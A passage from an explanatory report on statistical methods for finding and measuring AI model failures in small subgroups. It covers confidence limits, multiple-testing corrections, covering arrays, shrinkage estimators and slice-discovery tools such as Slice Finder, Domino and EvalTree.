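The visitors' interests shape the ranking. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming or AI, a far larger share than most people would ask. Over 1,000 were only a greeting, such as "hi there". The models' replies to these were often almost the same, yet visitors still picked a winner 79% of the time, which adds noise to the ranking. Slightly reworded versions of one question, how many r's are in "strawberry", came up 205 times.

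Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets users pick the kinds of prompt they care about and decide how much each should count. An invented example shows why this can change the ranking:

| Share of votes won | Programming | Everything else | 30% programming | No programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 48% | 54.6% | 48% |
| Model B | 50% | 55% | 53.5% | 55% |

Model A wins on the website's mix of prompts, because 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 48% = 54.6%. But the pharmacy should choose Model B, because its customers never ask for help with code.

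Ten people used the tool to see how the rankings changed across different kinds of prompt. That is too few to show whether it helps people choose better models. Users could also end up choosing weights that favour the model they already prefer, and a company could advertise rankings using weights that favour its own model.

The slices in the tool also depend on the researchers' choices. Software sorted the prompts into 400 small clusters, a language model proposed broader categories, and the researchers moved 13% of the clusters by hand. More clusters would have described the prompts more precisely but left too few votes in each cluster to tell the models apart. When the researchers repeated the process with different numbers of clusters, they got 86% agreement on which prompts belonged to the categories where rankings varied most or least.

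Users can give more weight only to prompts already in the data. If no visitor has asked about a prescription in Welsh, the pharmacy can't find out from the leaderboard which model would handle that question best. The votes also record which answer people liked, and a visitor may well like a fluent answer that gives the wrong dose.

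## Finding and measuring small failing groups

Suppose an evaluator wants to test a chatbot in 10 languages, with 20 personas, 15 types of harm and 5 conversation lengths. These make

10 × 20 × 15 × 5 = 15,000

combinations, or cells. With 300 prompts in each cell, the evaluator needs 4.5 million responses and has to grade them all. Smaller samples cost less, but they can miss a failure completely, and anyone who searches thousands of small samples for the worst one will also find failures that aren't real.

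### What a clean result can rule out

If a cell's true failure rate is p, the chance that n prompts produce no failures is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% limit is the failure rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Prompts, with no failures | Upper 95% limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
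| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A cell with 25 safe answers out of 25 could therefore still fail about one time in nine.

With only a few failures, the textbook margin of error is unreliable. For one failure in 25, it gives a range from −4% to 12%, even though a failure rate can't be negative. *meval*, a toolbox for testing medical imaging models (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), instead uses the Wilson interval, which gives 0.7% to 19.5% for the same result.

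These calculations assume that the test cases are independent, but ten rewordings of one request are not. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this problem in speech recognition, using 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. Treating every recording as independent gave strong evidence that race and gender interact, but averaging each speaker's recordings first removed that evidence.

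### A thousand slices and fifty false alarms

If the evaluator tests 1,000 slices for a higher failure rate than expected and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, about 50 will look worse even if no slice is worse than any other. Even with eight independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^8, or 34%, as Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) point out in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*.

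The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 1,000 slices is then tested at the 0.005% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%.

The correction also makes it harder to detect slices that really do fail more often. If the chatbot fails 5% of the time overall and each slice has 100 prompts, the evaluator needs 10 failures to flag a slice without the correction and 16 with it. A slice with a true failure rate of 12% has a 77% chance of being flagged without the correction but only 14% with it.

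Sutariya and Petersen use a refinement called Holm–Bonferroni. It ranks the slices by p-value, which is the probability of a result at least that bad if the slice were no worse than average. The smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/1,000, the next below 0.05/999, and so on until one fails. This gives the same protection against false alarms as Bonferroni and never flags fewer slices. Another method, Benjamini–Hochberg, allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the flagged slices. That makes more sense for a first search, where a false alarm only means checking a slice again. On census data, Chung and colleagues found that Benjamini–Hochberg detected more real differences than Bonferroni but also raised more false alarms.

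Evaluators can also run fewer tests by comparing each group with one reference group instead of with every other group. For 32 groups, this takes 32 tests instead of 496. Sutariya and Petersen choose as the reference people who differ from the group on every trait that defines it, so they compare young women with older men.

With that choice, the test can miss a failing group entirely. In the pharmacy's table from the start of this report, the phone line failed 20% of older women and 20% of younger men, but no one else. The reference group for older women is younger men, so the test would find no difference. Comparing older women with all other callers would have shown failure rates of 20% and 6.7%.

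An evaluator who tests only the worst-looking of 1,000 slices still has to correct for all 1,000, because picking that slice meant looking at all of them. If the first round flags 60 slices and the evaluator tests those again on new prompts, the second round needs a correction for only 60 tests.

### Covering every pair of conditions

Software testers can avoid running all 15,000 cells by using a covering array. This is a list of tests in which every pair of values appears together at least once, such as Zulu with a nurse persona, or fraud with a long conversation. There are 20 × 15 = 300 pairs of persona and harm type, and each test covers only one, so the list needs at least 300 tests.

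Here, exactly 300 combinations are enough. The evaluator numbers the values of each condition from zero and creates one combination for each pair of persona p and harm type h. The language number is the remainder when p + h is divided by 10, and the conversation length number is the remainder when p + 2h is divided by 5. Every pair of values from two different conditions then appears in at least one combination. With 300 prompts per combination, the evaluator needs 90,000 responses instead of 4.5 million.

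The saving depends on failures having simple causes. NIST researchers studied failure reports for conventional software in the early 2000s and found that most failures did. In medical devices, one or two conditions were enough to trigger 97% of the failures the researchers could classify. For a web browser, the figure was 76%. No failure in the systems they studied needed more than six conditions.

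It isn't clear how far this carries over to language models. A conventional program usually fails every time the triggering conditions are present, so one test per pair of conditions will find the fault. A chatbot may fail on 5% of attempts, so each pair still needs many prompts.

The array also misses most combinations of three or more conditions. It contains only 300 of the 3,000 combinations of persona, harm type and language, so it has a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs in only one of them. Covering every set of three conditions would take at least 3,000 tests. When a cell fails, any of its six pairs of conditions could be responsible, so the evaluator has to change one condition at a time to find the cause.

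### Borrowing data from similar groups

A hospital can't add patients to a small group the way an evaluator can write more prompts. Herlihy and colleagues worked with samples of 5,000 diabetes patients, which included 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and six Hispanic women over 80. Dividing the patients by race, age and gender produced 32 groups. Eight of these had fewer than 10 patients, and nearly half had fewer than 25.

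The usual approach calculates each group's score from that group alone. Herlihy and colleagues instead fit one model to all the groups at once. If Z_a is the measured score of group a and μ_a is its true score, they assume that

Z_a = μ_a + random error

μ_a = θ₀ + θ · φ_a

Here φ_a is a list of facts about the group, θ₀ is a baseline and θ says how much each fact raises or lowers the score. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 is the baseline plus adjustments for being Hispanic, for being a woman and for being over 80, along with one for that exact group. The list also includes averages such as the number of hospital visits in the previous year. The method chooses the values that minimise

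Σ_a (n_a/σ²)(θ₀ + θ · φ_a − Z_a)² + λ Σ_j |θ_j|

The first part measures how far the estimates are from the measured scores. It weights each group in proportion to its size n_a, because larger groups have more reliable scores. σ² is the variation between individual patients. The second part penalizes every adjustment. If λ is zero, the estimates equal the measured scores, and as λ becomes very large, every group gets the same estimate. Herlihy and colleagues set λ by repeatedly holding out a tenth of the data and choosing the value that predicted it best.

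To test the method, they trained a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and treated its results on about 74,000 admissions as the truth. They drew 20 samples of 5,000 admissions and compared the estimates from each with the truth on six metrics. Structured regression was much more accurate than the usual approach, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the truth about as often as they should. A hospital would need data on roughly 56% more patients to narrow an interval by 20% with the usual approach.

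Two older and simpler methods did almost as well, so most of the benefit comes from sharing data between groups rather than from this particular model. None of the three can give precise estimates when the sample contains too little information. The intervals for missed high-risk patients stayed so wide that Herlihy and colleagues called the comparison inconclusive and warned against reading it as proof of equal treatment.

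### When borrowing hides a real outlier

The same sharing can hide a group that really is different. The effect is easiest to calculate for empirical Bayes, one of the two simpler methods:

estimate = average + τ²/(τ² + σ_a²) × (measured rate − average)

τ is the typical difference between groups and σ_a is the random error in this group's measured rate. Suppose the pharmacy's line fails 5% of calls on average and groups typically differ by 3 points. It fails 6 of 10 calls from older women who stammer. With ten calls, σ_a is about 6.9 points, so the fraction is 0.16 and the estimate is

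5% + 0.16 × 55 ≈ 14%

If the line really fails 60% of these callers, the estimate is 46 points too low. With 1,000 calls, the estimate would have been about 57%.

The raw count is much more alarming than the adjusted estimate. A group with a 5% failure rate would produce six or more failures in ten calls only about three times in a million, so this result is statistically significant even after a Bonferroni correction for 15,000 cells. The pharmacy should therefore publish the raw counts next to the adjusted estimates.

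Structured regression had a similar but smaller effect on the speech data. Five commercial systems made the most errors on Black men and the fewest on white women, and the method moved the estimated error rates for both groups towards the average. The estimates moved further when Herlihy and colleagues counted speakers instead of recordings, because the groups were then smaller. Nobody knows the true error rates for these systems, so the adjustment may have removed noise or understated a real gap.

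Another remedy is to create synthetic test cases. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023) train a generator on the real test data and use it to produce extra records for small groups. This gave more accurate estimates for those groups than the real records alone. But the generator has no new information about those groups and fills the gaps with patterns from the rest of the data, so it can hide a group that differs from the rest. They train several generators and treat disagreement between them as a warning, although generators trained on the same few records could all make the same mistake.

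### Why nobody can check every subgroup

All these methods start from a list of groups, which becomes impractical to make when there are many traits. A subgroup can require a trait, exclude it or ignore it, so 10 yes-or-no traits give 3^10 = 59,049 possible subgroups, and 30 traits give about 200 trillion.

Kearns and colleagues studied whether a computer could find the unfair subgroups without checking them one by one. Their example of fairness gerrymandering was the classifier that approves only Black men and white women. They measure unfairness to a subgroup as

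share of the population × difference from the overall approval rate

If the four groups are the same size, the value for Black men is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, because they are a quarter of the population and their approval rate is 100%, compared with 50% overall. The value is zero for Black people as a whole and for men as a whole, because half of each group is approved.

Kearns and colleagues proved that searching for an unfair subgroup is essentially the same problem as learning to predict the classifier's decisions from people's protected traits. In the example, someone who guesses from race alone is right half the time, while someone who guesses "approved" for Black men and "rejected" for everyone else is right 75% of the time. A rule that predicts the decisions better than chance points to a subgroup that the classifier treats differently, and knowing an unfair subgroup makes it possible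 to predict better than chance.

This connection means that finding unfair subgroups can be extremely slow in the worst case, because computer scientists already had strong evidence that finding the best such rule can be. Under standard assumptions, no method can always find the unfair subgroups in a time that grows only moderately with the number of traits, even when each subgroup is a simple combination such as "Black, female and over 60". In practice, though, ordinary machine learning often finds good rules in real data, and an auditor can use the same tools.

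Kearns and colleagues tried this on a model that predicted which of 1,994 American communities had high rates of violent crime. One program trained the model while another searched for the subgroup with the most unequal false positive rate, using 18 traits such as the racial make-up of the population and the police. Each time the second program found a bad enough subgroup, the first corrected for it. The final models ranged from 21% error with no detected unfairness to 12% error with an unfairness of 0.025. Always predicting low crime would have given about 30% error.

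A result of "no detected unfairness" may have missed the worst subgroup, since the search wasn't guaranteed to find it. The measure also allows large gaps in small groups. For approval rates, a limit of 0.01 allows a gap of only 2 points for half the population, but up to 100 points for 1% of it. Kearns and colleagues accept this because no one can reliably estimate the rates of tiny groups. As a result, the measure can hide failures on those groups, just as an average can.

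### Searching for slices automatically

Several tools look for failing slices that nobody has thought to name. They differ mainly in the kind of data they need.

Slice Finder, the tool that Chung and colleagues built, takes the rows of a table, the correct answers and a model's predictions. It starts with slices, or groups of rows, that share one value, such as "married". It flags a slice if the model's average error is higher there than on all the other rows and the difference is both statistically significant and large. It then narrows the unflagged slices by adding a second condition, and later a third.

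This means it never divides a slice it has already flagged. If it flagged all women, it would never report that the model was failing on older women in particular. It also lists slices with fewer conditions and more people first, which suits a developer who wants to improve the average but not someone looking for a small group.

Chung and colleagues ran the tool on a model that used US census data to predict whether people earned over $50,000. Two of the top five slices were small groups of 94 and 67 people with particular capital gains. The other three overlapped heavily, since most of the married people (14,065) also appeared in the slices for husbands (12,463) or wives (1,406). The researchers also tested the tool by scrambling half the answers in slices they chose at random. It recovered more of the affected rows than a method that grouped similar rows together, but real failures rarely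 fall into such clearly defined slices.

Failing groups are harder to find in images, because images don't come with columns of attributes to search. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Some of these models learn to look for the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment, so they miss patients who haven't been treated yet. If nobody has recorded which patients have a drain, searching the recorded attributes won't reveal the problem.

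Domino takes the images, the correct labels and the model's predictions. It first converts each image into a list of numbers, using a system that places images near text with a similar meaning. It then groups images that are alike in content, label and prediction, so that similar mistakes fall together. Finally, it describes each group with the phrase closest to it.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they knew which slice was failing, covering photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The slices were rare in the training data, had misleading cues like the chest drain, or contained wrong labels. Domino found 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and named the slice exactly in 35% of settings. Because it missed nearly two-thirds of the known failures, a search that finds nothing is poor evidence that a model has no failing slices.

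### EvalTree and language models

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a benchmark and a record of which questions the tested language model got right. A language model writes a short description of the skill each question needs. Software groups similar descriptions, then keeps dividing the groups until it reaches single questions. The result is a tree with broad skills at the top and narrow ones below, and a language model names each branch.

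EvalTree then works down from the top, testing whether accuracy on each branch is significantly below a level the user chooses. It reports a branch only if accuracy is also significantly below that level on all its sufficiently large sub-branches. If a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at arithmetic, EvalTree continues down the tree instead of reporting "algebra". Slice Finder leaves out this step. On a mathematics benchmark, EvalTree showed that GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry with trigonometry.

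Zeng and colleagues tested the method in three ways. On new questions, models did worse on the weaknesses it reported than on those reported by two rival methods. In invented results with ten planted weaknesses, it usually recovered them more accurately than the rivals did. Training a model on extra material aimed at the reported weaknesses raised its mathematics accuracy 2.5 times as much as training it on general mathematics material. The researchers do not correct for the number of branches tested, so some reported weaknesses may be due to chance. They leave users to allow for this by choosing a stricter significance level.

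In votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), EvalTree found a branch about ethical and inclusive communication where two small, weak models ranked well above GPT-4. Many of the prompts there were toxic requests, and voters had tended to prefer the models that complied. GPT-4's apparent weakness was its refusals, so a developer who trained it to stop refusing would have made it less safe.

EvalTree is also less suited to finding failures that depend on the user's persona or the length of the conversation. It uses a language model to describe the skill each question needs, without the question's specific content, and groups questions by skill. Two identical requests from different users would therefore probably end up on the same branch. An evaluator who suspects that the user matters would have to add information about the user separately.

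### Do people draw the right conclusions?

When a tool returns twenty photographs, someone still has to work out what they have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people do this. They asked 15 computing students to look at groups of photographs in which a model had often failed to spot an object, such as a train or a giraffe, and to describe where the model does badly. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar tool called PlaneSpot, and some were made up of random mistakes.

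The researchers then collected new photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than usual. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching photographs to check. The students' descriptions were correct 73% of the time with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with random mistakes. Only Domino's advantage over random mistakes was statistically significant.

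Students' descriptions were no more likely to be correct when they fitted most of the photographs in a group. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were right 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions from the two tools. The three students who looked at each group all gave the same answer for only a quarter of the groups, including one of broccoli on pizza.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that the tools mislead people because they select for errors. Suppose a model spots 90% of stop signs in snow, the same as in other weather, and the data contain 200 snowy photographs. The tool may show only the 20 that the model got wrong. A user would then blame the snow, because they wouldn't see the 180 snowy photographs that the model got right.

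Some of the students asked to see other photographs for this reason, and Johnson and colleagues propose tools that look for examples that contradict a user's theory as well as examples that support it. Finding both kinds is fairly easy with a chatbot. An evaluator who suspects that the chatbot fails nurses writing in Welsh can write 300 new requests from such nurses, send the same requests without saying that the writer is a nurse and then in English, and compare the failure rates.
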